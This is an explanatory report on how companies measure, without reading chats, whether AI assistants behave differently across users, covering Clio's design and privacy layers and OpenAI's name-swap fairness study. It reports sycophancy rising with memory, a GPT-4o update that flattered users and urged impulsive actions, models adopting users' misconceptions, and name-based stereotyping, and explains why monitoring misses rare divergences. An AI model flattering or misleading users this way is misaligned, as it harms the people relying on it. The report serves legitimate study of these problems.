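# Privacy-Preserving Aggregate Analysis of How Deployed AI Assistants Behave with Individual Users

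## What aggregate analysis measures and why assistants differ between users

In aggregate analysis, researchers study many conversations between people and an AI assistant but release only counts, categories or descriptions of groups. The companies that run the assistants do most of this work, because they hold the records. Typically a language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the topic was or whether the assistant disagreed with the user. Software adds up the answers, and analysts see the totals. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does this with Clio, its system for summarising conversations without staff reading them. OpenAI has run comparable studies of ChatGPT.

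A harder use of the method is to find out whether an assistant behaves differently with different people. Some difference is unavoidable because people ask for different things. Per-user divergence is a systematic difference in an assistant's behaviour between users that their requests don't explain. Suppose two people describe the same quarrel with a friend and ask who was in the wrong. If the assistant consistently reassures one and criticises the other, its behaviour has diverged.

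### How one model comes to behave differently

All users of a given version of ChatGPT or Claude talk to the same model. The model writes each reply from its context, the text supplied to it at that moment, which differs from person to person. The context includes the user's request, with its particular wording and tone. The model also picks its words partly at random, so someone who asks the same question twice can get two different answers. This random variation isn't divergence, but it makes divergence harder to measure.

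Many users also write custom instructions, a standing note about who they are and how they want replies to sound, which the company adds to each new conversation. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) distinguishes these from memory, which is information the assistant keeps from past conversations and uses in later ones. Users can reread the custom instructions they wrote, while memory builds up as they talk about other things.

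*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) breaks a memory system into three steps. The system extracts short snippets from a conversation, later retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and formats them into the context of a new conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a redesigned memory, shows how memory can change the answer to an identical question. A user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, recommends one particular trigger, and warns that a single trigger probably won't work with both units. OpenAI presents this as an improvement, and for this user it surely is one.

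OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April, and free users had it by September. In April 2025 ChatGPT started drawing on all of a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved memories, and free users got a lighter, short-term version from June. Gangwar (2026) reported a redesign of ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date Claude's memory to September 2025 for Team and Enterprise customers, October 2025 for the Max plan, with Pro to follow, and March 2026 for free users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that memory is now on by default for individual plans, but that it excludes subjects such as health and religion unless the user allows them.

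Users choose little of what is saved in an assistant's memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, obtained the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the 2,050 saved memories followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "save". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that about 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. OpenAI describes those early saved memories as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember, which is hard to reconcile with either count. A user whose assistant has come to behave differently from other people's may not know why.

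Two experiments have tested whether this changes behaviour in ways users would not want. Both studied sycophancy, which is agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for a different response. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint at wrongdoing. With no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36% of the time. Adding a short memory profile summarising a student's chats raised those rates by 45 and 33 percentage points. Adding the full chat history raised them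 by 12 and 2 points.

The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full history but showed no significant change with the profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some models also shifted when the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations (Llama 4 Scout by 15 points), so part of the effect comes from length alone.

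A rise of this kind is a difference between users with a history and users without one. It does not show that the assistant treats one long-standing user differently from another, and Jain and colleagues found no significant link between this form of sycophancy and a student's gender, politics or personality as the model understood it. They did find tailoring to the individual in a second task, in which the model explained political topics. Its replies moved toward a student's own views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had guessed those views correctly.

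Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems can make a model more likely to adopt a user's misconceptions. They generated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, passed them through three commercial add-on memory systems, and counted how often a model switched from a previously correct answer to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the plain chat history in view and 41.2% of the time with memories extracted by a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. Extraction tends to keep the user's claim and lose the correction that followed it. When the simulated user conceded the error, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

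Neither team could test the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders cannot access it through the companies' programming interfaces. The experiments show that memory can make an assistant behave differently with different users, but measuring how much it does so in the actual products requires data from real users' conversations.

### Why companies study real use without reading it

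In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well in tests on prepared questions and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI added that memory had made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

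Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Clio* that tests before release can only look for problems someone has thought of. Such tests miss more when an assistant has memory, because a test account lacks the two years of confidences a real user may have shared. But the GPT-4o episode shows that aggregate data can mislead too. The trial was an aggregate study of real use, based on approval ratings and usage patterns, and its results were misleading because nobody had used it to answer the right question.

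Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons against having employees read a sample of chats instead of analyzing them in aggregate. People tell assistants sensitive things about their lives and businesses. Reading conversations all day is repetitive and can expose the reader to distressing material. With millions of messages arriving daily, a team could read only a small fraction of them. Scale alone would not rule out sampling, so privacy is the main objection.

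### Requests, behaviour and variation between users

Studies of this kind can measure what users ask, how the assistant behaves, or how that behaviour varies between users, and these are easy to confuse. For example, the number of conversations that contain a medical question measures what users ask, while the share of those conversations in which the assistant suggests seeing a doctor measures how it behaves. Neither figure shows whether the assistant always sends some users to a doctor and never sends others with similar symptoms.

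Averages can hide differences between users. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions that used model classifiers (language models prompted to label conversations) to detect signs of emotional engagement. These signs were rare overall, and even among heavy users of the voice feature, they were frequent only for a small group. The researchers cautioned that effects on such a small group may not show up in platform-wide averages.

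Whether a study can detect differences between users that an average would hide depends on its unit of analysis. Conversation-level analysis treats each conversation separately, while user-level analysis links each person's conversations before aggregating. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, provides an example of linked data. Its messages are grouped into sessions, and a user identifier links each user's sessions into one long thread. The data cover 9,586 users and 16,511 sessions, so at least 2,661 users had only one session and therefore nothing to link.

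The choice of unit of analysis can change a finding. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found significant trends across the whole population but much weaker ones within individuals, whose habits barely changed. They studied how people use the assistant, but the same problem applies to studies of how the assistant behaves. A population can shift because its members change or because different people start using the assistant, and researchers can't tell which happened unless they link conversations from the same user.

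### Splitting the variance

Statisticians express the distinction by splitting total variance, the usual measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within users + variance between users' averages

For a behaviour that either occurs in a conversation or doesn't, each user has a rate *p*, the share of their conversations in which it occurs. If the average of *p* over all users is *m*, the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*). The part within users is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and the part between users is the variance of *p*.

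Suppose a behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, appears in 2% of conversations. Every user might encounter it 2% of the time, or 2% of users might always encounter it and everyone else never. The total variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 in both cases, but it lies entirely within users in the first and entirely between users in the second. The two cases call for different responses from the company, because the first suggests an occasional slip, while the second means that a fixed group of people consistently gets a bad assistant.

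A sample of one conversation from each of 50,000 users would contain about 1,000 that show the behaviour, whether the behaviour is spread evenly across users or concentrated in some of them. Sampling 50 million users this way would not distinguish the two cases either.

Suppose analysts instead draw two conversations from each user. Under the even spread, if one occurrence does not make the next more likely, the chance that both show the behaviour is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, which is about 20 users. Under the concentrated spread, both conversations show the behaviour for 1,000 users. The table adds a case in between.

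| How the behaviour is spread (invented figures) | Users who meet it twice | Users who meet it once | Users who never meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user, 2% of the time | 20 | 1,960 | 48,020 |
| 4% of users, half the time | 500 | 1,000 | 48,500 |
| 2% of users, every time | 1,000 | 0 | 49,000 |

In every row, 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations show the behaviour. The share of users who meet it twice equals *m*² plus the variance between users. With *m* = 0.02, *m*² accounts for 20 of the 50,000 users, and any surplus over 20, divided by 50,000, is the variance. A surplus of 980 users therefore gives a variance of 0.0196. Two conversations per person show how much users vary, but not how that variation is distributed. If 1% of users always met the behaviour and everybody else met it about 1% of the time, around 505 users would meet it twice, which is hard to tell from the middle row.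 Separating those two cases would take more conversations from each person.

So measuring divergence between users requires linking each person's conversations. Analysts can partly avoid this if every conversation carries a label, such as whether memory was switched on. They can then compare the averages of the labelled groups, but they will detect only differences associated with the label.

Linking each user's conversations is necessary for measuring divergence, but it isn't sufficient. Assistant behaviour varies between users partly because their requests differ. A person who asks for feedback on poems every night will get more praise than one who asks for help with spreadsheets. An analyst therefore has to compare similar requests, or hold the request fixed as Jain and colleagues did. Labelling errors are another problem, because a classifier that misinterprets one person's dialect or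 sense of humour will do so in every conversation, and the result looks just like an assistant that treats that person differently.

Ignoring the connection between conversations from the same user can also mislead a study that isn't about divergence. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examines 202 conversations from just four people. It reports that 67 relationships between measures looked statistically significant when the data were pooled, but only 35 held up when the analysis treated whole conversations as the independent unit. Fifteen of those 35 failed when the analysis resampled users instead, and eight changed sign in at least one run that left out a single user. A check based on four people is crude, but their 202 conversations still provide much closer to four pieces of evidence than 202.

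### What connecting conversations does to privacy

Personal information means details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Tamkin and colleagues include a village of 100 people and a business of 15. One conversation may contain little personal information, but a year of conversations joined together usually contains a good deal. In the memory records that Dash and colleagues collected, personal data as European law defines it appeared in 28% of individual memories but in the memories of 91% of participants. For the law's most protected categories, such as health, the figures were 7% and 54%. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap between the share of memories and the share of participants is too large for labelling errors to explain.

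The most common protection is an aggregation threshold, the minimum number of users or conversations a group must contain before anything about it is released. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group too small to keep. Counting only conversations is not enough, because fifty chats can all come from one person, and a summary of them would describe only that person. Clio therefore sets minimums for both conversations and separate accounts. To count accounts, a system has to know which conversations share one, so even conversation-level analysis relies on some linking of conversations to accounts.

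Thresholds resemble an older idea, k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002. A table of records is k-anonymous if every person in it shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes patients' illnesses with their ages, towns and occupations, and sets *k* at ten. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, town and occupation can narrow the search to no fewer than ten records. A known weakness is that if all the matching records list the same illness, they still reveal the neighbour's diagnosis.

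K-anonymity works on tables whose identifying columns are known in advance. A written description of a group of conversations has no columns, and any phrase in it could identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues say this makes k-anonymity hard to apply to Clio's summaries. They say the same of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or one person's data can change what is released. A threshold on group size alone gives a weaker guarantee than either method. It ensures that a group has many members, but a description of fifty people can still include a detail that applies to only one of them.

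The number of affected users, whether 20 or 1,000, shows whether cases are concentrated or evenly spread. Publishing that number without any description of the users would expose almost nothing about anyone. The privacy risk arises earlier, when someone inside the company links each user's conversations to count them. It rises again if analysts want to know why those 1,000 users are affected, because they must then describe what the users have in common, and each added detail shrinks the group. A person whose assistant has come to endorse one peculiar delusion over two years of memory is a group of one, and any sensible threshold on group size will remove the case.

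Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that research with Clio looks only at broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". Read literally, this permits counting how many users encountered a behaviour twice, but not examining what happened to any one of them.

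## Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without reading them

Anthropic published the design of Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", in December 2024 and now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used it for studies they designed themselves. The fullest technical account is still the 2024 paper by Tamkin and colleagues, which prints most of the prompts and settings. Its performance figures are for a version that ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models Anthropic has since replaced, so they do not measure the present tool.

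### From a chat to a category

A Clio run starts with a random sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations, giving short and long chats the same chance of selection. At other times they sampled Claude's individual replies and then kept one entry per conversation, which favoured long chats because they contain more replies. A behaviour that mostly appears in long conversations will therefore look more common when analysts sample replies. Analysts can also narrow a sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about each chat, such as whether it relates to US politics.

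Claude then reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, called facets. Some facets, such as the number of turns, need only ordinary software. For others, Claude writes a sentence or two, always in English whatever the language of the chat. The most basic of these is what the user's overall request was.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats gathered by offering people free access to OpenAI's models. In one chat, a player of the Roblox game Jailbreak asks why their crew would want to play ranked three-a-side matches when the top crews are online. The player asks the assistant not to "focus on generic stuff" and writes "skill improvement" in mocking alternating capitals. Claude summarises this as a request for reasons to play top crews "beyond just generic skill improvement", which leaves out the mockery. The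 summary also names the game, although the published prompt includes an instruction to leave out proper nouns.

Next, a second model turns every summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers calculated so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Software sorts the embeddings into clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

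total = sum, over all conversations, of (distance from the embedding to its cluster's centre)²

Analysts choose *k* based on the sample size, and *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would show how much coordinated misuse could occur before it formed a cluster of its own.

Claude then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a name of at most ten words. It works from 50 random summaries from the cluster and uses the 50 nearest summaries outside it to identify what sets the cluster apart. The Jailbreak question went into a cluster named "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings".

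A large run yields thousands of clusters, too many for anyone to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. Software first sorts the cluster names and descriptions into neighbourhoods of about 40, since all of them together might not fit in Claude's context. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent category, and renames each parent to suit the clusters it received. The number of categories shrinks by roughly the same ratio at each level. If *L* is the number of levels, that ratio is

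(number at the top ÷ number at the base)^(1/(*L* − 1))

If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 clusters at the base and 10 categories at the top, each level has one tenth as many groups as the level below, so the middle level has 100.

Clio placed the Jailbreak cluster under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", and then under "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". Each name is a reasonable generalisation of the one below it, but the top one is too broad to show that the chat contained a question about tactics. None of the names show how the assistant replied, because the facet covered only the request. Analysts who want to learn about replies have to write a separate facet for them.

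Analysts view the clusters as a map or a tree and can colour them by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for Claude to read them.

### Privacy layers

Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection. First, Claude summarises conversations under instructions to omit personal information. An aggregation threshold then removes clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude describes the remaining clusters, again under instructions to omit personal information. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains personal information.

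The printed prompt for cluster descriptions instructs Claude to be "as descriptive as possible" and does not mention privacy, so the privacy instruction may be in a part of the prompt that changes between runs. Tamkin and colleagues do not give the threshold either. Simon Willison's weblog reported in December 2024 that the goal was at least 1,000 users behind every cluster. That seems inconsistent with the cost estimate, which assumes clusters of 100 conversations, unless the 1,000 refers to users in all traffic and not just in the sample. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums substantially, after outside auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though they could not identify any user.

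The final check uses a scale from 1 to 5.

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a handful of people | A named man's argument with his named girlfriend |
| 2 | A particular organisation, school or community | A jingle for a named start-up |
| 3 | A group of several thousand | An invitation to visit the writer in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of further context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
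| 5 | Nobody | An analogy for the difference between two data types in Python |

Tamkin and colleagues treat scores of 1 and 2 as private and 3 or above as acceptable. The scale measures how identifiable people are, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In the auditing prompt, a discussion of a user's severe suicidal thoughts is one example of a 5, because nothing in it points to a particular person.

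To test the layers, Anthropic had the auditing model score text from 5,000 Claude conversations at successive stages. (A list of runs in the same paper gives the sample as 25,000.) About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all of the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The last result is weaker than it looks because it is based on descriptions, which are far fewer than conversations. Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many descriptions there were, but they assume 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that rate, 5,000 conversations would yield about 50 descriptions. Even with no leaks among 50 descriptions, the true leak rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 25,000 conversations, the upper limit would be a little over 1%.

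Tamkin and colleagues also took every score from the same automated auditor that serves as Clio's last layer, so any kind of personal information that the auditor fails to recognise would get past both the filter and the measurement. They therefore tested the auditor separately on 1,237 items. Of these, 607 were real cluster descriptions that preserved privacy, and the other 630 were such descriptions with invented personal information added, such as names, addresses and financial details. The auditor classified 98% correctly, which leaves about 25 errors. Tamkin and colleagues give only the overall figure, so it isn't clear how many of those errors were leaks that the auditor passed.

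An inserted name or address is probably easier to notice than several harmless details that identify someone only when combined. The test did not cover deliberate attempts to extract a person's details, such as those reported in *CLIOPATRA* in 2026. The layers apply only to research, because Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the threshold or the audit and can trace results to accounts.

### Accuracy on topics

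Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's accuracy by generating conversations whose subjects they already knew. Starting from 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, they used Claude to write 19,476 chats in 15 languages. After Clio had summarised and clustered the chats, they gave it the 20 category names and had it assign each cluster to the best match. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

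Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 chats about 18 harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the test data, because Claude was evasive when writing these chats and some categories overlapped.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort chats into broad subjects, with two reservations. Claude both wrote and read the chats, and a chat written to fit a category is tidier than most real ones. Supplying the category names also made the job easier. When Clio had to come up with its own, most were sensible, but it put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

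The researchers also read some real conversations to check the results by hand. They compared Claude's summaries with 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety software. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where Claude left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The researchers then reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Cluster names were accurate for 99% of the clusters of random conversations and 96% of the clusters of flagged ones. For the higher levels of the hierarchy, the figure was 97% overall.

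Only one of these checks involved a judgment about conduct. People and Claude separately rated how concerning the same 200 conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rankings correlated at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a strong correlation, but it only measures how similarly they ordered the conversations. If Claude had scored every conversation one point too high, the correlation would have been the same, but any count of "very concerning" conversations would have been badly inflated. The ratings also covered each conversation as a whole, so a harmful request that Claude refused might still score high.

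### Facets about the assistant's behaviour

Anthropic explains in a footnote to its guidance for the pilot's researchers, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), that it measured the published accuracy on facets about topics. In the 2024 paper, it did not validate facets that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and it tells researchers not to cite the accuracy figures in support of such facets.

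Behaviour is likely to be harder to identify than topic, which is usually plain from a chat's text. To recognise sycophancy, a reader has to know whether the user's claim is true or their plan is foolish, and the chat may not contain that information. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend and Claude takes the user's side, a second copy of Claude reading the exchange has only the user's account to judge from, and may share any bias that produced the reply.

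Small changes to a question can make the results misleading, and nobody reads the chats to catch the error. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks to avoid this. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tried their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. But WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one facet from the results it gave to the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

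Checking the accuracy of a behaviour facet conflicts directly with privacy, because the straightforward method is to have people read a few hundred real chats and compare their answers with Claude's, as Tamkin and colleagues did for summaries. Public chats avoid the intrusion, but they come from different users talking to different models, and few of those users have the long shared history that would make memory matter. Chats donated by volunteers would be a reasonable compromise, though volunteers may not be typical users either.

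One problem with behaviour facets, according to Anthropic's guidance, is that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. In an invented example about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, since reading is stationary. Likewise, if researchers ask for a criticism of Claude's conduct, Claude will find one in every chat, including those where it did nothing wrong. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such facets. It advises researchers to offer an explicit "nothing notable" option or to select the relevant chats with a separate classifier first.

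Clio's descriptions also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it was. Anthropic wanted Clio to help find misuse, so it told Claude in the prompts that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Claude's own inclination to mention even minor problems adds to the effect. When Claude describes a cluster, it may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". An exaggerated label does little harm when safety staff will investigate further, but a researcher who takes "uncritical sycophancy" as a finding may be misreporting conversations in which Claude agreed with a user who was right.

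In early results, the Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Both findings are plausible, but the same model judged both sides of each conversation, so its impression of one side could have affected its judgment of the other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had outside data to check against. It asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and found that estimates of this kind correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers. Few questions about an assistant's behaviour can be checked against an outside record like this.

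### Counting with fixed categories

Anthropic warns that two runs of Clio on the same data will produce different clusters, so differences in cluster size can reflect randomness rather than a change in the assistant's behaviour. For example, one run might put 4% of conversations in a cluster about excessive praise, and another run on the same conversations might put 2.5% there. Claude may have described some of the replies as "flattering" and others as "encouraging", and the embeddings then fell on different sides of a cluster boundary. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so a single published cluster can combine unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's consumer site covered several topics.

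Anthropic therefore recommends measuring how common something is with categorical questions, which have a fixed set of answers. One such question is whether the assistant disagreed with the user at any point. Software only has to count the answers. The definition stays the same between runs, and unlike cluster membership, the answer for one chat doesn't depend on which other chats are in the sample.

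Categorical questions have a further advantage, which is that researchers can measure their errors and correct for them. If a model classifier detects some fraction of the real cases and raises some rate of false alarms, then

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that a behaviour occurs in 2% of chats, and a classifier detects 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 3% of the other chats. The classifier will flag 1.8% + 2.94%, or 4.74%, of all chats. That is more than double the true share, and about 62% of the flagged chats are false alarms. Someone who knows both error rates can recover the true 2% by calculating (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3). Nobody can make this correction for an open-ended cluster, because error rates are measured against a definition, and the cluster had none before Claude wrote its description.

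Differences in error rates between groups are a bigger problem for studying per-user divergence. If the false-alarm rate is 5% for a second group of users and all else is equal, the observed share for that group is 6.7%. The assistant then appears to misbehave two percentage points more often with one group, even though it treats both identically. In an interview transcribed on Willison's weblog, a member of the Clio team suggested using the tool to compare how useful Claude's web development advice is in English and in Spanish. Clio can make such comparisons because it can treat language as a facet. But the usefulness facet would first need checking in each language, because usefulness is a matter of judgment and the small differences in topic accuracy between languages are weak evidence that Clio assesses it equally well in each.

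False alarms matter most when the behaviour is very rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules about 0.002%. If these are shares of the whole sample, 0.002% is five conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would have produced about 250 false alarms. The 0.002% figure is therefore believable only if the method made almost no false alarms or somebody checked the flagged conversations.

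Open-ended clusters are still useful for finding out what kinds of chats make up a count. Tamkin and colleagues combined clusters with counts in a study of Anthropic's safety classifiers, the software that flags harmful chats. For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of chats that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed showed where to look for errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged chats in which people wanted help with their résumés or discussed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, topics that nobody would have written a yes-or-no question about in advance.

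### Why a rare divergence disappears

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio only finds patterns that recur across many conversations and isn't useful for rare ones, however serious. They also say it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio is particularly likely to miss a divergence confined to a small number of users.

If Claude's memory led it to endorse false beliefs for 500 people, and each had 20 affected conversations during a study, there would be 10,000 affected conversations. If the study sampled 250,000 of the 250 million conversations in that period, or one in 1,000, the sample would include about ten of the affected ones.

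If analysts cluster the sample by request, those ten conversations will be scattered among cooking, tax, relationships and whatever else the users asked about. If they cluster by a facet about Claude's behaviour, the ten may have similar summaries, but k-means is unlikely to give them their own cluster, because it minimises the total distance over all 250,000 conversations and ten barely affect that total. If they did form a cluster, it would probably fall below the aggregation threshold, and Clio would drop it or merge it with another. A categorical question would count the ten if someone had thought to ask it, but with a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would also wrongly count about 7,500 others, making the ten hard to find.

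A sample 100 times larger would contain about 1,000 affected conversations, which might well form a visible cluster. But analysts would still have to count how often each account appeared to see that the same 500 people were affected repeatedly.

The original sample would hardly ever allow such a count, because a user with 20 conversations, each with a one in 1,000 chance of selection, has about a one in 5,000 chance of appearing in it twice. Clio samples conversations or replies. To compare two conversations per person and reveal a concentrated problem, analysts would need to sample people first and then their conversations.

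Anthropic could change the sampling, but its current privacy argument partly depends on it. In its threat model for data shared with outside researchers, Anthropic argues that combining several studies is not an effective way to identify anyone, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic says it would have to revisit this reasoning if it supported research that follows users over time.

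## OpenAI's test of whether ChatGPT treats users differently by name

OpenAI has tested one way ChatGPT may treat users differently, without following anyone over time. In a study first released in October 2024, its researchers took real requests to ChatGPT, had the model answer them again under different users' names, and compared the answers. The study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness toward the person using the chatbot. Earlier research on bias had mostly looked at institutions that use AI to judge other people, such as an employer screening résumés.

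### How a name changes an answer

ChatGPT can get a user's name from custom instructions or memory, and the name then becomes part of the context of later conversations, even when it is irrelevant to the request. The model has learned from its training text to associate names with gender, and often with race or ethnicity. In an example from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE". The model suggests early childhood education projects when the user has a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user has a man's name. Each user sees only one answer, so neither would notice the difference.

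Ordinary chat records can't isolate an effect like this. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT uses simple language in 50% of its answers about schoolwork and 10% of its answers about code, whatever the user's name. If 60% of women's requests concern schoolwork and 40% concern code, women get simple language 34% of the time. If the proportions are reversed for men, they get it 26% of the time. The gap of eight points comes entirely from what people asked. In general,

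observed gap = effect of the name on identical requests + effect of differing requests

Answering every request under both names makes the second term zero, because everything in the context except the name stays the same. Analysts could instead try to match similar requests from men and women, but they would have to guess which features of a request matter.

Swapping the name on a real request can give the model contradictory information, as when a user who wrote "as a mother of two" is renamed Brian. The swap also measures only the effect of the name. ChatGPT may know a user's gender from other remembered details, which the swap doesn't change.

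### Comparing answers to private chats

To avoid reading users' chats, the researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers and report only the overall patterns. They call a model in this role a "language model research assistant". It judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype, and these judgments yield a rate, much as Clio's categorical questions do. It also wrote short descriptions of how answers differed between groups, which help researchers find differences they had not thought to look for, much as Clio's clusters do.

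Many differences are harmless, or are random variation that would appear even under the same name. One way to deal with this is to grade each pair twice, the second time with the names switched, and subtract:

net rate = share flagged with the true names − share flagged with the names switched

Suppose the grader flags 1,100 of 100,000 pairs with the true names and 1,000 with the names switched. The net rate is the difference, 0.1%. If names had no effect on the answers, each pair of answers would be equally likely to occur in either order, so the net rate would average zero however prejudiced the grader was. Subtraction does not remove the error when names cause a real but harmless difference that the grader mistakes for a harmful one.

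Eloundou and colleagues applied their method to six OpenAI models and millions of interactions. The requests covered 66 tasks in nine areas of use, and the names were associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Such a study needs to be large because the effect is rare. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 pairs of answers, and doing so for each of the 66 tasks takes more than six million.

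OpenAI reports that names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% of cases for older models in some areas of use. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates. Open-ended tasks with long answers, especially story writing, produced more stereotypes than other tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for better answers, significantly reduced these stereotypes.

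The researchers found no difference in overall answer quality between groups, but they did find differences in style. Stories tended to have a protagonist whose gender matched the user's name, and users with female-associated names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often. Whether simpler language is worse depends on the request. It might suit a question about a recipe but be less useful to somebody preparing for a physics exam, and an average across all requests would not separate the two cases.

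The reliability of these rates depends on the grader. To check it, the researchers had GPT-4o and human raters judge the same public chats, so that the raters wouldn't see private ones. GPT-4o and the raters agreed more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity. Even with 90% agreement, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases of a behaviour this rare. The subtraction above would cancel many of the false alarms, but only those that come from chance differences. The study therefore gives good evidence that gender stereotyping by name was uncommon, and rather weaker evidence about race.

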